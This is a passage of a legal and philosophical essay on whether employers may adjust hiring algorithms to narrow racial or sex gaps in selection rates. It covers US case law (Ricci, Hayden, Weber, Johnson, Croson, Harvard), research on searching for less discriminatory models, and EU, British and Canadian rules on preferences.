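The alternative is no improvement by the standard of equal opportunity. Under the earlier 90% assumption, it selects 26.25% of the capable people in A and 33.75% of those in B. The gap is still 7.5 percentage points, as it was under the original model, but it now favours B.

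At least ten members of A lose their places in the switch, and the number may be higher because a model that weights the evidence differently also reorders people within each group. It might drop 25 members of A and bring in 15 other members of A, who would have their own objection to switching back.

The displaced members of A can't complain of a double standard, because their replacements rank above them on the only score the employer uses. That score predicts performance as well as the old one did. With separate cut-offs, the replacements would have had lower scores than the people they displaced. If the employer had trained only the alternative model, or had picked between the two by tossing a coin, few people would think it had wronged anyone.

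But the employer didn't toss a coin, and equal merit does not entitle it to break a tie by race. In *Taxman v. Board of Education of Piscataway* (1996), the Third Circuit held that a New Jersey school board violated Title VII when it had to lay off one of two equally qualified teachers and kept the Black teacher for the sake of diversity. Defenders can reply that the board compared two people by race, whereas this employer compares two procedures. This difference matters if the employer chooses between the models using old records, before anyone has applied, and the displaced members of A then have only a weak complaint. If the employer has already run both models on the 1,000 applicants, choosing a model means choosing a list of names. The difference then nearly disappears, and the complaint is strong.

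### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Black and colleagues want the law to require a reasonable search from anyone who uses such models for jobs, loans or housing. An employer would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Collect or infer applicants' race and sex, and measure the gap in selection rates.
2. Train many models, varying the features, the treatment of missing data and the technical settings.
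3. Set aside those that perform noticeably worse, and pick the one with the smallest gap from the rest.
4. Check on fresh data that the improvement lasts, record why the search stopped, and adopt the model or explain why not.

Employers already do much of this searching when they look for the most accurate model. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the search may achieve little if the original model makes few errors, that nobody knows beforehand which changes will help, and that the work costs money.

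The search for a less biased model can also end in disagreement, as it did at Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. An independent monitor examined Upstart's model with the company's permission and found that it approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white ones. By testing different combinations of features and settings, the monitor found several models with smaller gaps, whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably reduce accuracy. The two never agreed on what counts as equal performance, which a court would also have to decide. *The Fair Lending Model*, a 2026 study based on interviews with 35 people involved in fair lending, found that firms' search methods differ widely.

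Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, define equal performance more strictly than overall accuracy does. Their method solves this problem:

minimise gap(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀)

Here f₀ is the lender's model and f is the alternative. FNR is the share of good borrowers a model refuses, and FPR is the share of defaulters it approves. The alternative must not do worse on either, so a lender can't lose money because one rate was lowered by raising the other. The method considers every model that adds up weighted features. If none of them narrows the gap, the method can prove it, which would help a lender defend itself.

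Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three datasets and found a less discriminatory model every time, though for the more complex lending models they allowed each error rate to rise by half a percentage point. In one audit, the gap between two groups in the share of good borrowers refused fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3. The gains held up on new data in 15 of the 18 audits. Some of the results are implausibly good. In one audit, which used German credit records for about 200 people, the original model refused 36% of good borrowers and the alternative refused none, probably because it had memorised some of the records.

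A hiring rule can look perfect in court by merely reproducing past outcomes. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that someone who has seen all the data can always write such a rule. It could select exactly the people in the old records who succeeded, and then the same fraction of each group among later applicants. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in selection rates between groups on the new, but it would be useless for hiring. Employers normally guard against this by testing a model on data that wasn't used to build it, but by the time of a trial there may be none left. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must ask whether an alternative rule can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, which no formula can determine.

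They also worked out when arithmetic rules out an equally useful model with no gap. They measure usefulness as

U = share of capable people selected − λ × share of other people selected

where λ is the weight the employer puts on avoiding bad choices. A selection with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists as long as the original's usefulness is no more than

U* = 1 − min(n_A/n₊, λn_B/n₋) × (success rate in A − success rate in B)

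Here, n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not succeed. When λ is 1 and places are unlimited, U* is 0.88 in the example, compared with 0.27 for the original model. The limit of 100 places makes no important difference, since 60 capable people from A and 40 from B could fill them. An employer therefore can't claim that the gap is mathematically unavoidable. But the proof relies on a model that looks up who will succeed, so it doesn't show that anyone could build such a model.

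Finding the model with the smallest gap is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But Laufer and colleagues prove that an employer with full information could efficiently get as close to that minimum as it wanted. They also retrained models 100 times and kept the one with the smallest gap. On the Adult income records, this narrowed the gap on fresh data by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for a simple weighted formula, and about one for random forests. The weighted formula became less useful, while the random forests became slightly more useful. The method had no reliable effect on the German credit records. The example's switch from 80 and 20 to 70 and 30 narrows the gap by 4.2 points, which is plausible but near the upper end of these results.

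A search also has to stop somewhere. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, prove that after an employer has trained *t* models by the same random procedure, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

with confidence 1 − α. After 100 models, at 95% confidence, that is about 7%. If the best model so far leaves a gap of 4.2 points, one more can be expected to narrow it by 0.3 points at most. In their tests, the real gain had shrunk to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60. An employer could show a court this calculation as evidence of a good-faith search.

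Rejected applicants can rarely run such a search themselves. The straightforward methods require the trained model or much of its training data (*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, 2025), and the employer holds both.

### Ricci, Hayden and employers' fear of a lawsuit

Kim draws support from *Ricci*, which leaves employers free to design a fair test in advance. She reads the decision as protecting firefighters who had relied on an exam the city had promised to use. Future applicants haven't relied on an employer's old model in this way, so on her view the employer may replace it for them. Her reading explains part of the opinion, but the majority also objected that the city had acted solely because the higher scorers were white, and that objection doesn't depend on whether anyone had relied on the exam.

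*Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999) supports Kim's view more strongly. Nassau County, in New York, had agreed with the Justice Department to develop a police entrance exam with less effect on minority applicants. More than 25,000 people took an exam with 25 sections. Experts then examined the results and kept nine sections, which together predicted performance and produced a smaller racial gap. Unsuccessful applicants sued and lost. The Second Circuit held that intending to reduce an exam's disparate impact is not the same as intending to discriminate against everyone else. It also held that the county had not broken the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race, since it scored all candidates on the same nine sections.

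In *Hayden*, the county came very close to choosing a model by its racial results, and it did so after people had taken the test. But the trial court in *Ricci* relied on *Hayden* in ruling for New Haven, and the Supreme Court reversed. *Hayden* is therefore a safer guide for an employer choosing a procedure for future applicants than for one choosing after seeing applicants' scores.

King and Wang, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative* (2023), are lawyers at Littler Mendelson, a firm that represents employers. They found no case in almost 60 years of Title VII in which workers had won by proposing a less discriminatory alternative. Courts rejected one proposal for lack of supporting data and another partly because the employer's own method cost less. Employers have the data to support such proposals, but King and Wang say that well-meaning employers hold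 back because the law also forbids reverse discrimination. When an employer proposes the alternative, courts have tended to judge it as an affirmative-action plan.

King and Wang's remedy resembles Harned and Wallach's. The employer constrains how the algorithm analyses its training data but doesn't alter the selections. King and Wang also believe that the search for alternatives can supply the "strong basis in evidence" that *Ricci* requires, since it can find the equally good alternative that New Haven could not show. They are more cautious than Kim, who thinks an employer changing its model for future applicants needs no such evidence.

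Black and colleagues also deny that the 2023 Harvard ruling forbids the search. The universities in that case gave weight to an individual applicant's race, whereas a developer who compares models makes no decision about any individual. They concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. The distinction is thin, because training under a constraint is also a search through possible formulas, only faster. The practical difference is that in the search they describe, developers reject any model that performs noticeably worse.

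### Whether choosing by racial results is a racial motive

An employer that picks the model with the smallest racial gap has picked it for a racial reason, even if the model treats every applicant alike. Critics say this makes the choice disparate treatment. The counterargument relies on a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979).

Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil service jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney got the second-highest mark for one job, but the preference put her sixth, behind five male veterans. The Court found no sex discrimination. The legislators knew women would lose out, but their purpose was discriminatory only if they chose the policy "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its harm to women. By analogy, an employer that chooses the alternative model to help B accepts the loss to A but does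 not seek it.

The analogy is imperfect. Massachusetts wanted to reward military service, and the effect on women was a by-product. The employer's goal is itself racial, and with 100 places, giving ten more to B means giving ten fewer to A. But both conservative and moderate justices have accepted some racial goals when the means were neutral. Kim quotes Justice Scalia, who wrote in 1989 that a state could undo past discrimination by favouring small or new businesses. Justice Kennedy wrote in 2007 that school boards could consider neighbourhoods' racial make-up when deciding where to build schools.

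*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* tested the point. In 2020, Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam. It reserved places for the top students at each middle school in its area and gave credit for disadvantages such as poverty. Reviewers did not know applicants' race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%, and a group of parents sued. The trial judge ruled for them, finding that the board had wanted to change the school's racial balance.

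The Fourth Circuit reversed 2–1 in 2023. Applying *Feeney*, it found no evidence that the board had acted in order to harm Asian Americans. It also rejected the comparison with the previous year. Asian Americans had made up about 49% of applicants and received 54% of the offers, so in the majority's view the policy had not disadvantaged them. Judge Heytens added that courts had told schools for decades to try race-neutral methods first, and that it would be a "judicial bait-and-switch" to condemn those methods too.

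The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented, arguing that the appeals court had allowed officials to discriminate against any group as long as the group still did better than others. He reasoned that a successful group's continued success does not justify a policy that deliberately cuts its share.

The judges disagreed about the baseline, which is also central to Kim's argument. In the example, A supplies 60% of the applicants and still gets 70% of the places under the alternative model. A has suffered no disadvantage by the Fourth Circuit's measure, but has lost ten places by Alito's. Kim's claim that no earlier version sets the standard supports the Fourth Circuit's view, but it is weaker when an employer had a working model and replaced it because of who the model selected.

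The refusal to hear the case set no national precedent, and the case concerned the Constitution, not Title VII. Title VII may be stricter, since race need only be a motivating factor for an employer to be liable. If so, *Feeney* would protect a private employer less than it protected the school board.

If the employer had instead switched from the alternative model to the original because the original selected more members of A, hardly anyone would call that a neutral choice between equally good procedures. An employer that discards biased ratings can defend its decision with the races reversed, because it would have the same reason to discard ratings that favoured the other group. An employer that switches models only to narrow the gap in selection rates has to explain why that differs from switching to widen it. It can cite disparate-impact law, which directs employers to adopt equally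 effective practices with less impact. But this defence depends on a statute that the Justice Department now considers unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets it.

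## The case that limited group preferences are justified

Jason Bent, Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang are among the scholars Kim criticises for treating fairness measures as affirmative action. They accept that some constraints favour one group over another, and argue that the law allows such preferences within limits. Their defence requires a justification that Kim's approach in *Race-Aware Algorithms* avoids, but it doesn't depend on finding an error in the original model. For example, an employer whose model predicts well but selects few women may have no error to fix and no equally accurate alternative to adopt.

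### Weber and Johnson

In 1974 Kaiser Aluminum and the United Steelworkers union agreed to train production workers for skilled craft jobs at Kaiser's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana. Black people made up 39% of the local workforce but held five of the plant's 273 craft jobs, largely because craft unions had long kept them out. Kaiser chose trainees by seniority but reserved half the places for Black workers until their share of the craft jobs roughly matched their share of the local workforce. Seven Black and six white workers got places in the first year. Kaiser rejected Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, and he sued.

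The Supreme Court ruled against Weber by five votes to two in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Justice Brennan admitted that a literal reading of Title VII gave Weber's argument some force. But he held that Congress had passed the statute to open jobs to Black workers and had not meant to stop private employers from doing so voluntarily.

*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) comes closer to a dispute about scores. Paul Johnson and Diane Joyce applied for the same road dispatcher job at a public agency in Santa Clara County, California. Johnson scored 75 at interview and Joyce 73, and anyone above 70 was eligible. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. The agency's affirmative-action plan had a long-term goal of matching the makeup of the local workforce and a short-term goal of hiring three women for 55 expected openings. The agency's director counted Joyce's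 sex in her favour and promoted her, and the Court upheld the decision by six votes to three.

Together the two cases allow a preference under Title VII on three conditions:

1. There is a "manifest imbalance" in a job category that has traditionally been segregated.
2. The plan does not "unnecessarily trammel" other workers' interests or bar them from advancing.
3. The plan is temporary, at least if it reserves a set number of places. It may be used to reach a balance but not to maintain one.

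The rejected applicant has to prove that the plan is invalid. The employer does not have to admit past discrimination, and Justice Scalia complained in his *Johnson* dissent that the agency had no past discrimination to remedy. These conditions address the fear that a preference will become permanent or shut a group out. They do little to help Johnson, who scored higher, lost the job partly because he was a man, and could cite a statute that protects "any individual".

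### Which constraints Bent would allow

In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, Bent imagines an employer that has added a race-aware constraint to its hiring model. He thinks the constraint would probably fail the *Ricci* test, because an accurate model is arguably job-related and the employer would then have no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit. He argues that *Weber* and *Johnson* should govern instead, relying on *United States v. Brennan* (2011). In that case, the Second Circuit distinguished procedures designed in advance to help a whole group, which may be affirmative action, from decisions to throw out results because of who did well, which *Ricci* governs. The D.C. Circuit has also held that *Ricci* did not silently overrule the two older cases.

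The first condition is the hardest to meet. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruiting model that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Bent thinks Amazon could have used a fairness constraint when hiring for technology jobs, which men have long dominated. An employer with a balanced workforce could not use one, even if it knew that its new model would select very few women.

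Bent therefore proposes an extension that would let an employer add a preference before adopting a procedure if the procedure would otherwise probably produce a gap large enough to start a disparate-impact case, even if the employer could justify the gap. He suggests the four-fifths rule as a guide, so the gap in the 1,000-person example, where the ratio is 37.5%, would easily be large enough.

No court has adopted this extension, and it has lost much of its support since 2020. Bent drew on the EEOC's affirmative-action guidelines, which the commission has since rescinded. The extension also starts from the premise that disparate-impact law is secure, but the Office of Legal Counsel has issued an opinion calling on the Supreme Court to "update" *Griggs*, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) puts it.

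The other two conditions seem easier to Bent. A constraint on hiring or promotion denies people an opportunity but takes away nothing they already have. He would not, however, defend using strict demographic parity to choose whom to dismiss. Public employers also face strict scrutiny under the Constitution if a constraint counts as a racial classification, so his answer depends on how the constraint is designed.

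| Constraint | Under *Weber* and *Johnson* | Under the Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Strict demographic parity | Allowed in hiring, but may need an express end date | Most exposed, because it resembles a quota |
| A permitted range for gaps in selection or error rates | Should pass, much like a hiring goal | Safer than exact equality, but may still be a racial classification |
| Similar treatment of similar people | Should pass | May not be a racial classification at all |
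| Counterfactual fairness: the prediction would stay nearly the same had the person's race been different | Should pass | May not be a racial classification, since it protects every race alike |
| A constraint based on neighbourhood or another stand-in for race | Not separately assessed | On firmer ground, like a school district that draws its boundaries with race in mind |

All of these answers assume that the employer meets the first condition or that courts accept Bent's extension of it.

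Strict parity is less extreme than the plan in *Weber*. It would give group B 40 of the 100 places, matching its share of applicants, while Kaiser reserved half its places for a group that made up 39% of the workforce. But few lawyers would now advise an employer to copy Kaiser's plan. According to the law firm Venable's *The Department of Justice Is Expanding Its Definition of "Illegal DEI"* (2026), the EEOC's current chair called the two cases an "extremely narrow exception" in 2024 and wrote that a company can never use quotas or inflexible goals.

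Even a valid affirmative action plan cannot adjust test scores by race, because the 1991 ban makes no exception for such plans. Bent's argument therefore depends on his view that a hiring model is not a "test". He compares an employer using such a model to one that, under a valid plan, interviews white applicants with a school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. He thinks the ban doesn't cover the second employer, since grades are a hiring criterion and the employer hasn't tested anyone.

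Bent also predicts that constraints inside a model will cause less resentment than open preferences, because they have no easily identified victims. That may be true, but it is a poor reason to permit them. The within-group scoring of the 1980s was also hard for applicants to see, and its secrecy was one of the main complaints against it.

### How secure the two decisions are

Both decisions still bind every lower court. The Justice Department is trying to have them overruled in a suit it filed against Minnesota on January 14, 2026. Minnesota's state agencies must check whether they employ too few women, people with disabilities or members of certain racial groups, and set hiring goals and timetables if they do, according to SHRM's *Will DOJ Affirmative Action Case Reach Supreme Court?*.

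The department's main argument, made in its complaint, is that the text of Title VII contains no exception for affirmative action, so the majority in *Weber* had to rely on the law's "spirit". The present Court puts much more weight on text, which makes this the strongest point against the decisions. But the Court is usually slower to overrule its reading of a statute than its reading of the Constitution, because Congress can correct a statutory reading by ordinary legislation. Congress rewrote much of Title VII in 1991 and left both decisions alone. It also added that its changes did not affect affirmative action "in accordance with the law", though that phrase protects only what is lawful anyway.

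The attorney general certified the case as one of general public importance. According to the department's announcement (2026), this entitles the case to a three-judge panel and a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. In September the department dropped the parts of its suit that depended on particular hiring decisions, and it now challenges only the policy as written. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ retreats by walking back affirmative action hiring lawsuit* (2026) calls this a retreat, but the narrower suit could also bring the legal question to the Supreme Court with fewer facts in dispute.

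Minnesota has asked the panel to dismiss the case. The docket in Martire and Hefter (2026), *United States v. State of Minnesota*, lists the hearing for March 16, 2027, so a Supreme Court ruling is unlikely before late 2027. One of the three judges, Patrick Schiltz, dismissed a separate federal suit in August over a Minneapolis policy that protects teachers of colour from layoffs, but he wrote that the policy raised legal concerns, as Gupta (2026) reported in *Court*.

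The Supreme Court's recent direction also favours the department. Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Extend 'Colorblind Constitution' Embrace* traces the conservative justices' growing support for the view that government may not use race even to counter racial injustice. Olatunde Johnson's *Race, Affirmative Action, Antidiscrimination, and the Roberts Court* (2025) describes how conservative groups and the Trump administration are using the Harvard ruling against other race-conscious programmes. The Court could extend that ruling's reasoning to Title VII.

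Federal contractors must now certify that they run no unlawful diversity programmes, and a false certification can lead to heavy liability under the False Claims Act. Venable warns that the government may treat even a plan that satisfies *Weber* and *Johnson* as unlawful. A contractor could therefore reasonably give up a fairness constraint without waiting for a ruling, even if the courts would still uphold it.

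### From admissions to government contracts

Public bodies must also comply with the Constitution. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) look for a constitutional defence of fairness constraints and conclude that the law on university admissions cannot provide one.

At the time, universities could still consider race for diversity, within limits the Supreme Court set in two 2003 cases about the University of Michigan. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Court struck down the undergraduate college's policy of giving applicants from under-represented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it allowed the law school to weigh race without points as part of reading each application, so a university could prefer some applicants by race if it did not quantify the preference.

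An algorithm cannot work that way. Separate cut-offs for loans or jobs closely resemble Michigan's 20 points, and a model also expresses any other preference as a number. Bent had hoped that courts would accept race as one factor among many. Ho and Xiang reply that Michigan's college also counted grades, test scores, essays and family links to the university, and still lost. Better predictions are not enough to justify using a protected attribute either. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976) the Court struck down a higher drinking age for men, although 2% of young men and only 0.18% of young women had been arrested for drink-driving.

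Ho and Xiang consider the admissions rule both inconvenient and incoherent. A narrowly tailored preference should be no larger than necessary, and nobody can check that without knowing its size.

Government contracting has allowed explicit numerical preferences. Agencies set contracts aside for disadvantaged firms or adjust bid prices, as Stanford HAI's *A Legal Approach to Affirmative Algorithms* describes. A price adjustment is in effect a separate cut-off for the preferred firms. If an agency adds 10% to other firms' prices when it compares bids, a minority-owned firm that bids $1.05 million beats a rival that bids $1 million.

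The leading case, *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), shows how much evidence such a programme needs. Richmond, Virginia, required its main contractors to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. Half the city's population was Black, but minority-owned firms had received only 0.67% of its main construction contracts. The Court still struck the programme down, partly because Richmond had compared contracts with the whole population instead of counting the minority firms qualified to do the work. Richmond had also not identified any specific discrimination in its building trade, and the programme covered groups such as Aleuts, for whom the city had no evidence of discrimination.

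But the Court allowed a city with a strong basis in evidence to act against its own discrimination, or against discrimination by private firms that it had helped to finance as a "passive participant". Ho and Xiang base their defence on this part of the ruling. They propose that a public body may write a preference into its algorithm if it can prove that it is responsible for part of a gap, and that the preference should match the size of that part.

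In the 1,000-person example, the Court's comparison implies 25 places for group B, because B supplies 80 of the 320 capable applicants, or 25%. A comparison with all applicants would imply 40 places, because B supplies 40% of them. Equal opportunity also gives B 25 places, so *Croson* fits it much better than demographic parity. The common cut-off gives B 20 places, so the shortfall to investigate is five places, not 20. The employer still has to show how many of the five are its own fault.

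### Measuring the decision-maker's share

In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021), Xiang proposes answering such questions with causal inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened if one thing had been different. She argues that this suits American law, which defines discrimination as a decision made "because of" a protected attribute. It would also let courts distinguish between using race to widen a gap and using it to cancel an effect that race has already had on the data.

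Xiang contrasts this with a rule the federal housing department proposed in 2019. It would have protected housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected attributes nor close substitutes for them. The department dropped the provision in 2020. She worries that such a rule protects biased models that look neutral and leaves the people who try to correct them legally exposed.

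For an employer, the size of the permitted correction would be

correction = places B would have won without the employer's own discrimination − places B wins now

Suppose the employer is a public agency whose supervisors used to rate members of B lower than equally good colleagues from A. The agency retrains its model on ratings with this bias removed, and the common cut-off now selects 77 people from A and 23 from B. The correction gives B three more places than the 20 it had before. The agency is not allowed to make up the rest of the shortfall, which might come from unequal schooling or from discrimination by other employers.

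The number three is hard to establish. The agency first needs a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the supervisors, such as error rates or completed cases. It must then rule out innocent reasons for the lower ratings, such as harder shifts. But if the agency gave members of B the harder shifts because of their race, adjusting for shifts would hide part of the discrimination it is trying to measure. The agency also has no ratings for the people it rejected, who may have suffered most. It must also report a margin of error, and if the true figure could be anything from zero to six places, a court might well say that the agency had not proved its case.

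An agency that can correct its ratings no longer needs a preference, since the corrected model can treat everyone alike. It needs one only when past discrimination has made people less qualified today. If the agency had kept members of B out of its training courses for ten years, its records of their lack of experience might be accurate. Giving them extra points would then put some of them ahead of better-prepared applicants, and the agency would have to defend the points as compensation it owes to members of B.

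In Ho and Xiang's example, a university might find that its preference for the children of former students had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, and add 20 points to their scores to compensate. This would justify the same bonus that the Supreme Court rejected in *Gratz*.

Ho and Xiang's method meets the objection that fairness constraints are arbitrary, because it ties the size of a preference to the institution's own measured discrimination. It also helps justify displacing an applicant, since somebody else would probably have had the place if the institution had not discriminated. But the method offers nothing to many disadvantaged applicants, as Ho and Xiang concede. A new agency has no past discrimination to remedy. An agency that trains its model on a technology company's records may reproduce that company's bias without being responsible for it. And an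 organisation that can predict a biased result before it uses a model has no past discrimination to cite in support of a preference, although prevention would be better than a later remedy.

### What remains after the Harvard ruling

After *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), universities can no longer defend racial preferences by appeal to diversity, whether or not they award points for race. Ho and Xiang had already given up on that defense. The majority kept the remedial defense in a narrow form. It wrote that, outside education, its cases had accepted only two compelling reasons for using race: preventing imminent violence in prisons and remedying "specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute".

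The last few words affect the calculation because an institution must now have caused the gap by acting illegally. The 20-point example probably fails this test, since preferring the children of former students is not generally unlawful. The agency's biased ratings would qualify if they amounted to disparate treatment under Title VII.

Lower courts have since applied the remedial test strictly, as the Third Circuit did in *Massey*. In *Ultima Services v. Department of Agriculture* (2023), a federal judge in Tennessee stopped the government from presuming that members of certain minorities were disadvantaged when it awarded contracts to small businesses. He found that the government had not tied the presumption to specific past discrimination.

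Salib (2022), in *Big Data Affirmative Action*, argued that the Supreme Court had objected only to affirmative action programmes with weak evidence and a poor fit, not to affirmative action itself. He thought preferences based on data could easily do better. After 2023 that no longer looks easy, but his description of what the Court wants is still reasonable. A public body might defend a small, temporary correction for its own proven and illegal discrimination, but it could not defend demographic parity as a standing rule. The Constitution does not bind private employers, but if the Court overrules *Weber* and *Johnson*, it may leave them with a similarly narrow exception.

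### The European Union: a preference between equals

European law starts from the same individual right to equal treatment but limits preferences based on how the candidates compare, regardless of whether the employer has discriminated before. The EU's Court of Justice developed this rule in three cases about women in public employment.

*Kalanke* (1995) concerned a rule in the German city-state of Bremen that gave priority to a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women held fewer than half the posts at that level. The European Court of Justice rejected the rule because it guaranteed women "absolute and unconditional priority". *Marschall* (1997) concerned a similar rule for promoting teachers in another German state, which made an exception if reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The Court accepted this rule, reasoning that when a man and a woman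 are equally qualified, employers often choose the man because of prejudice about women's careers, so equal qualifications do not guarantee equal chances.

In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court considered Swedish rules that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman to certain professorships ahead of a better-qualified man, unless the difference between them was so great that the appointment would not be objective. The University of Gothenburg had appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist to a chair although its selection board ranked Leif Anderson higher. The Court held the rules disproportionate. It would allow a preference only between candidates with equal or nearly equal merits, after an objective assessment of each person's situation.

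An automatic score adjustment fails this test in two ways. Suppose A is men and B is women, and the employer lowers the cut-off for women until it reaches demographic parity. Every woman who gains a place has a lower score than every man who loses one, and nobody has assessed any of these applicants individually.

A European employer could do something more modest. Suppose seven men and five women are competing for the last seven places, and their scores around the common cut-off are too similar for the model to rank them reliably. Choosing strictly by score would give places to six men and one woman. If the employer assessed all 12 and found no reason to prefer any of the men, it could take all five women and two men. This would displace four men and make the final selection 76 men and 24 women.

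The Court allows stronger preferences at stages before hiring. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse that reserved at least half of certain training places for women, partly because men could train elsewhere. It also accepted rules that guaranteed interviews to qualified women. Many employers use algorithms only to decide whom to interview. A preference at that stage gives someone a chance to compete but does not determine who gets the job.

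Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets the providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health to detect and correct bias. Some read this as permission to go further. Providers may process such data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex does not count as sensitive data here, so the ordinary data-protection rules apply to it.

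In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this permission to a new Article 4a and extending it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Its draft also replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary", but the Council and the European Parliament restored the stricter wording in their negotiating positions in March 2026.

Either version covers only what data a company may hold. A provider can use ethnic origin to discover that its model underrates a group and then repair the training records, but it still has to satisfy equality law if it wants to add points for that group. The duty to delete the data is also hard to reconcile with separate cut-offs, because the provider would need to know each new applicant's group when the decision is made.

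The European rule meets the objection that preferences override merit, because it protects a man who is clearly better qualified. But it can also be criticized for doing too little. It helps a woman only if she is nearly equal on paper, so it does nothing for one whose record falls short of that because of earlier discrimination.

### Britain: no standing policy

Section 159 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 is also a tie-break. An employer may prefer a candidate from a group it reasonably thinks is disadvantaged or under-represented if that candidate is "as qualified as" the other. The preference must be a proportionate way to overcome the disadvantage or raise participation. The employer may not have a policy of treating the group more favourably in recruitment or promotion, so it must decide case by case.

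The meaning of "as qualified" was at issue in *Furlong v. Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019). Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man, applied to become a constable. An interviewer told him that he could not have done more, but he did not get a place. The force had treated all 127 candidates who passed the interview as equally qualified and given priority to those from under-represented groups. An employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against Furlong because of his race, sex and sexual orientation. It did not believe that 127 people could all be equally qualified, and it considered the measure disproportionate because the force had already begun to recruit more widely by other means.

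Cheshire had taken "qualified" to mean meeting a minimum standard, while the tribunal required a comparison of merit. The decision doesn't bind other tribunals, but it follows the wording of the Act closely. Separate cut-offs would break section 159 in two ways, because they favour people with lower scores and are themselves a policy of favouring a group.

Section 159 therefore answers the concern that a tie-break will become a quota in practice. It doesn't settle how an employer should decide that two people are equal. A model that calculates scores to four decimal places produces almost no ties, although differences that small are meaningless. An employer that rounds the scores can create as many ties as it wants. It is more sensible to treat scores within a certain band as tied and base the band's width on the model's measured error. With a poor model, however, the band might be wide enough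 to repeat Cheshire's mistake of treating unequal candidates as equal.

### Canada: a preference that is not discrimination

Canada's constitution treats a preference for a disadvantaged group as consistent with equality, rather than as an exception that needs to be justified. Section 15(1) of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees equality, and section 15(2) allows laws, programmes or activities that aim to improve the conditions of disadvantaged individuals or groups.

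The Supreme Court of Canada explained the second provision in *R. v. Kapp* (2008). The federal government had given three Aboriginal bands the exclusive right to fish for salmon at the mouth of the Fraser River for 24 hours and to sell the catch. John Kapp and other commercial fishers, most of them not Aboriginal, fished in protest. When the government prosecuted them, they argued that it had discriminated against them by race. The Court rejected their argument. It held that a programme does not violate the guarantee of equality if the government shows that the programme is genuinely meant to improve a group's position and that the group is disadvantaged and defined by race, sex or a similar ground.

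A government agency that lowered its model's cut-off for Indigenous applicants could probably meet this test. It would need some evidence that its purpose was sincere and that the lower cut-off could plausibly serve that purpose. It would not have to prove its own past discrimination, as in *Croson*, or show that the candidates were equally qualified, as in *Abrahamsson*.

The Charter binds only governments, but federal law takes a similar approach to larger employers in industries such as banking and telecommunications. The Employment Equity Act requires them to plan for better representation of women, Indigenous people, people with disabilities and visible minorities. It does not require them to hire anyone who lacks the essential qualifications for the work, and regulators may not impose quotas. "Qualified" here means meeting the minimum requirements, a reading the British tribunal rejected.

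*Kapp* answers the objection that equality law should not obstruct attempts to make people more equal. Under it, a displaced applicant has much less room to challenge a preference than under the American or European rules. The applicant can dispute the government's purpose, or whether the programme could achieve it. But because the Court looks mainly at what a programme is for, it matters little whether the preference reallocated five places or 20, or how far apart the candidates' scores were.

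## Whether the better-scored applicant has a moral claim to the place

A public agency's preference could be illegal in Ohio and lawful in Ontario, so the law alone can't show whether the preference wrongs the person who loses a place. Philosophers took up that question in the early 1970s, partly because it concerned their own jobs. Universities with federal contracts had to set hiring goals for racial minorities, and in 1972 the government added women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*, universities had expected the goals for minorities to change little because few members of minorities were earning doctorates, but women were earning them in large and growing numbers.

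To compare the arguments, take two people from the 1,000-person example. Alex ranks 70th in group A, so he gets a place under the common cut-off but loses it under demographic parity. Blake ranks 30th in group B and gains a place under parity. Alex has the higher score, though both would probably do the job well.

### Equal citizenship and the most competent applicant

Lisa Newton argued in *Reverse Discrimination as Unjustified* (1973) that preference defeats its own purpose. The laws that segregated the American South were unjust because they denied Black people equal standing as citizens. She wrote that an employer who favours Black or female applicants denies other people the same standing and "violates the public equality which defines citizenship". She also doubted that anyone could determine which groups had suffered enough to qualify for preference, or how much preference would compensate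 them.

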